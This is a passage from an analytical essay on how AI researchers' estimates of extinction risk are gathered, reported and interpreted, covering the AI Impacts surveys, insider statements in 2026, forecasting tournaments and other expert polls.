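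Scher and colleagues also claim a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that people should address. They cite another source for this, but the 38% figure follows three sentences later as if in support. Since 62% of respondents gave less than 10%, the figure can't show agreement that the risk is at least 10%. The survey fits the weaker claim that the threat is significant better, since someone who says 5% may well think so, and 70% of respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. But wanting more research is very different from wanting a ban, which AI Impacts didn't ask about.

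Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% risk is intolerable because governments routinely impose strict precautions, as in the nuclear industry, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and put millions of times fewer lives at stake. That argument doesn't depend on the survey. They use the survey to show that the 10% figure isn't just MIRI's own opinion, and 38% of respondents is enough to show that.

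### Grace's smaller claim

Grace has never claimed as much for the survey as campaigners do. Grace's first argument is that it refutes the idea that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Mitchell's 81 people seem few as evidence for "half of AI researchers", but they are enough for this purpose. If 81 published researchers give a 10% chance or more, the claim that there are none is false, whatever the response rate or the choice of conferences.

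In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace argues that a government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology already relies on a guess about its benefits and harms, even if nobody writes it down. Without a trustworthy model, Grace says, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. Grace similarly told IT Brew that researchers are "relatively informed about the topic" even though the future is hard to guess. Grace also said on a podcast that answers can be very noisy and "still some good evidence" once averaged, a remark that Weiss-Blatt quotes as an embarrassment.

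A sceptic can reply that an unstated guess at least doesn't have the apparent precision of a survey figure or the authority of 2,778 scientists. A minister who admits to guessing may be more cautious than one who believes experts have measured the danger. Grace's argument works best when people who quote the number also state its uncertainty, and the examples from 2023 and 2024 show that they rarely do.

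### Named insiders in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, public statements by AI company researchers had become a new kind of evidence in the argument about extinction. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, published a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios counted over 110 million views by the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

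Axios set Hubinger's figure beside those of other well-known people, including Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20%, and did not mention a survey. A companion piece, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), shows how widely such people disagree. Yampolskiy's estimate is 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who now runs AMI Labs, calls every figure a wild guess and thinks doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, who had defended the 2023 survey against its critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano joined OpenAI's board that same week. At the end of the month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction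 and called that "ridiculously high". Reuters reported this in a story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

These estimates are stronger claims than the survey's. Hubinger spoke of AI killing all humans within ten years, without mentioning disempowerment. A 10% risk in a decade is about 1% a year, which would add up to 65% over a century if the rate stayed the same. Hubinger probably doesn't expect a steady rate, but the calculation shows that "10% within a decade" is a far more alarming estimate than "10% within 100 years" or "10% ever". AI Impacts never asked its respondents about a single decade, so its survey can't be used to check Hubinger's estimate.

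A named insider also has advantages over an anonymous respondent. Reporters can ask Hubinger what the number means and why it is so high, and Hubinger has seen systems that most conference authors have not. Survey respondents had about sixteen minutes for all the questions and no chance to explain their answers. But they were paid the same whatever they answered, while people may suspect an employee's motives for giving a warning. Axios reported that many people thought Hubinger's post was a blunder, and others thought it was "fear marketing" by a company weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

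The same errors appear in reports of personal estimates. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton's 10–20% as the chance of extinction within the next three decades, and immediately adds that there is no consensus. Axios' main story omits the thirty years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 10–25% for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". That need not mean extinction, yet the figure appears in lists of people's odds of doom beside estimates of extinction.

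Selection bias is a bigger problem for individual testimony than for the survey. AI Impacts can report how many people it invited and how many didn't respond, but a journalist who collects striking estimates has no such record. A researcher at Anthropic who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand has little reason to post about it, and the post would be unlikely to get 110 million views. The videos in which Nanda appeared came from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, and Reuters describes the project as an attempt by people who worry about AI to reach the public directly. The videos are meant to show what worried insiders think, and they do, but they can't show how many insiders are worried.

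Testimony has nevertheless had a greater effect on politics. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for fellow senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers" for the week after Coxon's post. Opponents have also changed what they criticize. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, responds to Coxon and to a one-sentence warning that hundreds of AI researchers signed in 2023. Klainerman argues that nobody has shown that machines can keep improving themselves without human help, and considers confident predictions of imminent extinction irresponsible. The essay does not discuss response rates or medians, which were the main issues in dispute in 2023.

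The survey may have lost ground partly because its figures are old. AI Impacts' announcement of the 2024 round contains no extinction medians, so a journalist writing in September 2026 could cite either survey answers from October 2023 or a statement Hubinger made that morning.

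## Whether AI researchers can forecast extinction

The extinction estimates of Evan Hubinger and the anonymous survey respondents share a weakness as evidence. These researchers know how to build AI systems, but the chance of extinction also depends on how companies, governments and armies behave, and on what it would take to kill or permanently subdue eight billion people. Publishing a paper at NeurIPS doesn't show that someone understands those things. Grace and colleagues concede much of this objection, calling their respondents "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", who may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that will shape AI. They also cite research in which subject specialists predicted poorly.

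Forecasters usually improve by finding out whether they were right. A meteorologist learns the next day whether it rained, but nobody has ever received this feedback on a forecast of human extinction, and if extinction occurred, no one would be left to check the forecasts.

### Past cases, theory and track record

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of the objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They start from the premise that a government owes a justification to people whose freedom it limits. If it forbids a company to release an AI model openly, citing experts' 10% estimate of the risk is an adequate justification only if the experts can explain that figure to someone who doubts it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the ways a forecaster might do this and conclude that none works for extinction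 from AI.

The usual way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and estimates based on different sets of drivers might differ by 20%, which is accurate enough for selling insurance. People have compared extinction from AI to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these cases contain no information about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

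Forecasters can sometimes rely on theory when they have no past cases. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls as size grows, and can calculate from physics how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate when machines will match people by assuming that they need about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is shaky and has no bearing on whether people would lose control. A reader commenting on the essay added that astronomers can calculate the danger from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, then estimate how much a defence would help. AI has no such baseline, because it doesn't exist without human activity, and companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, since customers want products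 that obey them. An estimate of 5% therefore includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent the disaster, and the AI Impacts respondents had no way to say what they had assumed.

The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's track record. Somebody who has predicted hundreds of elections well might deserve trust without explaining each number. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the skill may not carry over. Few people would believe the same person's forecast that aliens would land within a year. They also argue that scores can't be used to identify people who overestimate rare events. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and a second does the same but never goes below 1%. The two answer different questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Each forecaster would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under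 one common scoring rule, or a trillion under another, for one to be 95% sure that the first would outscore the second.

Those totals apply when only one question in a hundred is about an event so rare that the two forecasters disagree. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the first rule. Large errors would show up with fewer. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the probability of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Researchers could therefore identify people who overestimate rare events in general. Whether those people also overestimate extinction from AI depends on whether forecasting skill carries over, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still applies to that question.

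Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and they then spend their careers among others who believe it. In the AI safety community, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. Scoring rules also encourage high estimates, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens can receive an infinite penalty. A person with a wide range of estimates therefore does best to report a number from its higher end. Averaging many answers doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. They conclude that surveying researchers and publishing the combined numbers is "misinformative and should be ignored by policymakers".

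The selection argument is plausible but incomplete, because researchers may also underestimate the risk. People who find the technology frightening may stay out of the field, and people who earn their living from it have a motive to play down the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor set these reasons aside, partly because they find them less persuasive and partly because they think those who ask governments to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That burden of proof is a defensible rule for legislators, but it doesn't show that the true risk is lower than 5%.

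### The guess in every policy

Grace's reply that every policy on AI already rests on a guess applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice. They want governments to adopt policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and those policies need no estimate. But they also reject restrictions on AI development. If a restriction would prevent a catastrophe and cost a hundredth as much as the catastrophe would, a government that refuses it is acting as though the chance of catastrophe were below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that restrictions don't prevent the catastrophe and probably make it more likely. Another reader objected that this is a confident claim about a risk that, by their account, nobody can estimate.

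Grace's reply shows that somebody has to guess, but not that AI researchers guess better than anyone else. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace lists experts' "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions as the first of the survey's serious limitations. Because the respondents disagree so widely, most of them must be far from the truth, even if their average is close to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the other side that people can usefully forecast AI milestones, and that a good record on milestones is evidence that someone will predict later ones well. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about 39 specific tasks as well as human-level performance in general, so part of the respondents' record can be checked.

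### Two dates for nearly the same event

AI Impacts asked some respondents when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asked others about full automation of labour, meaning that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, but the two groups' answers were about 70 years apart.

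| 2023 survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance | 2027 | 2037 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2047 | 2116 |
| Median answer for the chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The gap was more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022 as well, so it isn't an accident of one sample. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and had then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a particular surgeon probably brings obstacles to mind that the phrase "every task" does not. They most often named a job in the category "Computer and Mathematical", the one closest to their own work.

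Respondents' forecasts also depended on how AI Impacts asked for dates. It gave half the respondents a probability and asked for the year, and gave the other half a year and asked for the probability. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

The last line of the table comes from Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, which reanalyses the 2023 answers. Adamczewski found that others had reported the HLMI date far more widely than the date for occupations, and recommended combining the two. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining the dates stops people from quoting whichever suits them, but 2073 is a compromise between two groups who imagined the same event differently, and it may not have been any respondent's view. Adamczewski also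 shows that respondents disagreed widely within the groups. For automation by 2048, the middle half of the estimates ran from 1% to 60%.

The inconsistency bears on the extinction figures, particularly on the variant about the next 100 years. A respondent who expects HLMI around 2047 leaves about 75 years after it in which a disaster could happen. One who is thinking of the full automation of occupations considers it only slightly more likely than not by 2123. If catastrophe requires machines that capable, the second respondent should give a much lower answer, and nobody knows which milestone respondents had in mind when they wrote 5%.

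### What machines had proved by the end of 2026

Two of the 39 tasks were about original research in mathematics, and by the end of 2026 the forecasts for both looked badly wrong. One was to prove theorems fit for the top journals "routinely and autonomously", including coming up with the theorems. The other was to solve one problem from a list of long-unsolved ones, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents expected the first just before HLMI and the second just after it, both around the middle of the century. They expected a machine to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before either.

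On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. A day later the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, having run several independent checking programs, certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their reasons.

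Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven, in September of the same year, and that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on the day of the Riemann proof.

The Riemann proof doesn't strictly meet the survey's description, because an expert guided Claude for months. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that most of the hundreds of results OpenAI published in October came from a single prompt each. Since guided work has produced the hardest proofs and unguided work has produced hundreds more, it would be unreasonable to rule out a leading laboratory meeting the second milestone within a year. The first milestone is less clear, since it also requires machines to think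 of the theorems, and people had posed most of these problems. Even so, the respondents were off by roughly 20 years on one of the most famous tasks on the list.

One early success doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, since events with a 10% chance do happen. The respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and may have allowed something similar for the mathematics. It is harder to excuse how little they changed their mathematics forecast after the first year of ChatGPT. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, but the typical estimate for publishable theorems hardly moved.

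### Whether errors about speed matter to the risk

A critic can use the mathematics forecast to dismiss the 5% estimate. Machine learning researchers ought to know more about what AI will soon be able to do than about how civilisations end. If they misjudged AI's progress by 20 years, their estimate of extinction risk deserves little weight. A campaigner can reply that the respondents underestimated AI, so the danger is closer than they thought and their 5% is probably too low. Williams quotes the question of whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

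The critic's inference is sounder, though it supports less than critics may want. Evidence that somebody forecasts badly is a reason to rely less on their estimate, which could be too high or too low. Anyone who rejects a 5% estimate can't simply replace it with 0%. They need some other estimate, and it could be higher.

The campaigner's inference works only if faster progress makes catastrophe more likely, not merely earlier. The chance of catastrophe this century is *hc*, where *h* is the chance that HLMI arrives and *c* is the chance that it then leads to disaster. If *h* is 80% and *c* is 6%, the product is 4.8%. If HLMI were certain to arrive, the product would rise only to 6%. If it also arrived too soon for anyone to make it safe, *c* could double, making the product 12%. The campaigner's argument therefore depends almost entirely on lost preparation time, and the mathematics milestones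 provide no information about that.

The respondents didn't connect speed with danger in this way. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, but the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell by about a third.

The respondents expected machines to solve famous open problems in mathematics at about the same time as they could do everything else that people do. Machines have now solved such problems, but they still can't do every human task, let alone do it more cheaply. Either HLMI is much nearer than 2047, or ability in mathematics is a weaker sign of general ability than the respondents supposed. In the second case, they were wrong about what HLMI would be like as well as when it would arrive, and they were estimating the consequences of a machine that may never exist in the form they imagined.

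### The tournament of 2022

If AI researchers lack forecasting skill, one option is to ask skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 15 experts on existential risk in general. Participants spent months giving probabilities, writing down their reasons and trying to persuade each other, and those who succeeded earned money. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. They hoped that participants would do this best by working out the right answer, since careful people would be likely to reach it too.

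Narayanan and Kapoor and Grace and colleagues report the same medians for human extinction caused by AI by 2100.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. In a world of eight billion people, the two medians imply 240 million and 30 million expected deaths. Estimates varied even more within the groups. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. The experts' 75th percentile was at least a hundred times the superforecasters' 25th percentile.

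The AI experts' 3% is lower than the AI Impacts median but compatible with it, because the tournament question covered only extinction by 2100, while most of the AI Impacts questions included severe disempowerment and had no time limit. The superforecasters' figure is hard to reconcile with either result, although it too is far above the one in 30 million that members of the public gave after seeing the odds of other rare events.

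Months of debate barely narrowed the gap between the two groups, and the organisers wrote that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. If the groups had disagreed because each knew things the other didn't, paid debate should have brought them closer. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. To Narayanan and Kapoor, this suggests that there is too little evidence to change anyone's mind, so people keep the beliefs they started with. They also read the participants' written reasons and found no quantitative models of how powerful AI would turn out, only speculation that anyone might offer. In one scenario, an AI accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run better.

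Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts if they had to choose, since people trained in forecasting have outperformed subject specialists in other fields. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the tournament's short-term questions, whose answers were by then known. It found that the superforecasters and the specialists had been about equally accurate, and that both had expected slower progress in AI than took place. These results give little reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower estimate of extinction risk or the specialists' higher one.

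### Newer forecasts, newer errors

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, alongside a sample of the public. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. These dates are easy to quote without the condition, but combining the two gives the experts about a 40% chance by 2050. The definition was also easier to meet than that of HLMI. The system has to outperform a very good professional on nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour, but it doesn't have to do physical tasks such as folding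 laundry or wiring a house.

The panel also forecast AI progress over a shorter period. It predicted the length of software task that the best AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert needs for the task. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's model Mythos. Most of the growth that the panel expected over eight months had occurred in under three weeks.

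Forecasters who expect fast progress have done better on questions like these. Epoch AI, a research group, checked 421 people's predictions for 2025 from a survey by the website AI Digest. The median forecast was almost exact for a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% against an actual 40.7%) and for a test of machine learning research. It was too high for a well-known coding test (88% against 80.9%) and 20 points too low for a cybersecurity test.

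The forecasters made larger errors on questions about the wider world than on questions about test scores. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. That question was among the most closely related to catastrophe, and the forecasters underestimated the danger.

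These 421 people were mostly young AI professionals whom AI Digest had reached through its newsletter and social media, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome. They predicted benchmark scores well, but Epoch AI found that those who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate for 2025 as those who expected it later. People with very different views of where AI is heading can agree about next year's test scores, so accuracy on those scores can't show whose view of the long run, including the risk of extinction, is right.

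## What other surveys of experts found

Nobody can yet score a forecast of extinction, so the most practical check on the 5% median is for another team to ask a similar group of researchers the same question and compare the answers. The closest attempts so far are the 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, whose median of 2% came from a reworded question, and the 2022 forecasting tournament, whose AI experts gave 3% for extinction alone. Several other teams have surveyed experts on AI risk, but they mostly polled different kinds of people, asked for something other than a probability, or both.

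### Six surveys with six questions

In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. A team at University College London later received more than 4,000 replies from AI researchers in over 90 countries, a response rate of about 4%. Karanam describes the team's open question about what worried respondents, and Tech Brew (2025) reports respondents' views on how AI should develop.

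Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to explain the disagreement rather than measure the risk. Field emailed mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, along with about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and a group of AI safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons.

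Two polls from early 2026 did ask for a probability, but the respondents had gathered to discuss the subject. One polled attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk. The other, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled a Harvard University audience.

| People asked | Date | Invited and replied | Question | Result |
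|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-processing researchers | 2022 | 480 replied to an open call; about 5% of the target group took part | Whether AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% agreed |
| AI researchers in over 90 countries (UCL) | Results in 2025 | Over 4,000 replied (4%), which implies roughly 100,000 invitations | "What worries you most about AI?" | Mostly not the existential threat |
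| Machine learning authors, students and some safety researchers | Results in January 2025 | 1,090 invited, 111 replied (10%) | "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% agreed |
| International AI experts (Delphi) | Late 2025 | 272 took part | Chance of "catastrophic" harm within five years, for each of 24 risks | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 |
| Attendees of a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | 59 agreed to publication of their answers | "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" | Median 25%, mean 34% |
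| Audience of a Harvard book talk | March 2026 | About 180 present, 89 answered both before and after | Chance of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment if companies proceed "largely unimpeded" | Median in the 40–60% band before, 60–80% after |

These results neither confirm nor contradict the 5%, and the language-processing survey shows how hard they are to compare. Anyone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing a disaster on the scale of nuclear war should agree that it *could* cause one, yet only 36% of respondents agreed. In AI Impacts' survey of the same year, three-quarters gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above zero. The two groups may have held different views, but it is at least as likely that many people took "could" to mean something like "has a serious chance of". On that reading, the 36% is close to the 38% of AI Impacts' 2023 respondents who gave an extremely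 bad outcome at least a 10% chance. This apparent replication depends on a guess about how respondents understood "could".

The UCL result seems to point the other way. Karanam says the team's question about what keeps researchers up at night produced "a very different story" from the popular picture of computer scientists fixated on a long-term existential threat. But a researcher may put extinction at 5% and still write that misinformation is the biggest worry, since false information is already spreading and extinction is unlikely. An open question brings out what people think of first, whereas AI Impacts required its respondents to think about catastrophe and estimate its probability. Karanam does not treat the UCL answers as forecasts, and says they are valuable for showing how those closest to the technology perceive its risks.

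The UCL survey is much larger than AI Impacts' surveys, but its response rate was only 4%, so a critic who dismisses AI Impacts' results because 15% is too low cannot rely on it. The 96% who didn't respond might include the researchers most worried about extinction or those least interested in discussing risk. One advantage of the UCL survey's open question is that it gives people who think extinction is a silly subject no reason to quit.

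### A million deaths and eight billion

Putting the 10% from Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study beside the 10% in "half of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance" will mislead readers, because the Delphi figure covers harms far short of extinction. The panel's definition of "catastrophic" harm included, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. A million deaths is one person in 8,000, and a severe hurricane can cost more than $100 billion.

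The panel gave its highest probability of catastrophic harm, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons. It gave competition between developers 16.6%. Those figures assume that companies and governments carry on as they are. Assuming practical precautions, the panel still put five risks above 10%, including unemployment and inequality, and all 24 above 5%.

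The 18 risks are not independent, so their probabilities cannot be combined as if they were. Doing so with a 10% chance for each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Competition between developers, for example, is dangerous because it makes other harms more likely, and Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping someone to make a biological weapon would fall under two of their headings. They also warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line, and that experts may have pictured different kinds of harm when they gave a probability. One expert could have been estimating the chance of financial losses while another was estimating the chance of mass death.

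Campaigners can cite the study as evidence that a large and varied group of specialists expects serious damage from AI within a few years. It does not address how often such damage would end in extinction. Unlike AI Impacts' respondents, its panellists had three rounds in which to correct misunderstandings, but they also read each other's reasons before answering again, so their later opinions were not independent.

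### Choosing the people

Among the 59 summit attendees who allowed publication of their answers, the lowest estimate was 5%, the same as the median estimate in AI Impacts' surveys. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

The question also differed from AI Impacts' in having a deadline of 2100, which should lower the answers, and in not mentioning AI, which should raise them. One attendee who thought full extinction hard to bring about had mostly counted other routes, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. But differences like these are unlikely to explain a fivefold gap in the median. People who think the risk is one in a thousand seldom make a career of reducing it, and the organisers of such a meeting have little reason to invite them. The published results include a warning that the group is self-selected and probably skews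 towards people who had already concluded the risk deserves attention.

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the organisers invited people partly for agreeing with a certain cluster of ideas, gave them memos by prominent members of that cluster, polled them, and then reported that leaders of the field agreed. The reply was that attendees' votes had decided which memos became prominent and that many people had probably answered before reading them. This dispute hardly matters for the 25% median, because several hours of reading might move an estimate only a few points, while the attendees were at the summit because they had worked on existential risk for years.

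Attendees gave high estimates but did not agree about what to fear. On average, they leaned slightly towards giving fewer resources to the danger of misaligned AI taking over, and 73% wanted more for the danger of people using AI to seize power. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not be bad in every case. A campaigner who reported the 25% as "AI safety leaders see a one-in-four chance of extinction" would therefore misreport the views of at least some attendees.

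The Harvard event had an even higher median. It was a talk on a March evening by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then put counterarguments to Soares for about 35 minutes, and they wrote up the results together. The audience chose to attend a talk with that title, so it was not representative of any wider group, and nearly three-quarters of the 89 did not work or study at a university.

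The event also provides the clearest evidence that the result depends on who is asked, because one of its questions had the same wording as two earlier polls. Kestin and Soares asked whether people agreed with the one-sentence 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

| Group | Date | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
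| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | About 40% |
| US voters | July 2023 | 70% |
| Audience, before the talk | March 2026 | 93% |
| Audience, after the talk | March 2026 | 96% |

AI advanced considerably between 2024 and 2026, which may explain some of the 53-point gap between the undergraduates and the audience before the talk. That progress cannot explain why voters in 2023 agreed much more often than undergraduates did a year later. An advocate could quote agreement rates from 40% to 96% for the same sentence, and the lowest and highest rates both come from the same university.

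Interviews with leading researchers have the same weakness. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 20 of 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people. Of those who accepted, seven had written papers found by searching for terms such as "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI could improve itself faster and faster, and ten came through personal connections or recommendations from earlier participants. The interviews are a good source for how such people reason, and Field and colleagues did look for people who disagreed, but the result doesn't estimate how many AI researchers in general hold the view. Even within this group, academics were more doubtful about explosive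 growth than researchers at the leading companies.

People who work on AI risk also answer surveys about it far more readily than other researchers do. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists two surveys of safety and governance specialists. One got 44 replies from about 117 people (38%), and the other got 75 from 135 (56%). Some of the difference from other researchers must come from the mailings, which were small and in one case went out partly through colleagues. Still, the rates suggest how much a general survey might over-represent specialists. Suppose 2% of the researchers on a mailing list work on AI risk and half of them reply, while 14% of everyone else does. Specialists would then make up about 7% of respondents. If all of them gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and 37% of the other respondents did, the survey would overstate the share giving that answer by about three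 points. This bias is small compared with the difference between surveying a mailing list and surveying people at a summit.

Experts' estimates of extinction risk seem to depend less on their profession than on how concerned they are about the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts of AI progress between professions on its standing Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Individuals within each group disagreed widely. The comparison covered AI progress rather than risk, but if the same pattern held for extinction, replacing machine learning authors with economists would change the median much less than replacing them with people who attend meetings about extinction.

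Kauk questioned 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. The models don't count as another group of experts, because they may have learnt the published survey answers in training.

### Familiarity with the arguments

Field wanted to know why researchers with similar training disagree so much about catastrophic risk. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. Their beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, that AI systems will have no goals of their own, and that people can always switch them off. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and they knew the safety literature better.

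Safety researchers differed most from the others on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. They averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. For the statement that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, the averages were 1.29, 2.93 and 2.71.

There were only about ten of those safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship, so their averages describe a narrow group. They had little effect on the totals. Even if all ten agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, removing them would reduce the share who agreed from 77% to about 75%.

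It is easy to read too much into the 77%. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Since 77 and 43 add up to 120, at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements if the same people answered both. It is sensible to think both that researchers should worry about catastrophe and that people exaggerate it. A campaigner and a sceptic could therefore each cite a large share of Field's respondents, including some of the same people.

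Field's explanation is that many researchers have never encountered the main arguments. The figures for unfamiliarity look striking at first.

| Concept | Never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem (making AI systems pursue what people intend) | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI whose work is too hard for people to check directly) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence (the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as survival) | 63% |
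| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better) | 77% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data) | 43% |
| Markov random fields (a way of representing how many variables depend on each other) | 41% |

According to the abstract of Field's paper, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. The table of results contradicts this, because 63% had never heard of the concept or had only heard of it, and the other 37% knew at least a little about it. The 21% seems to be the share who knew it fairly well or well.

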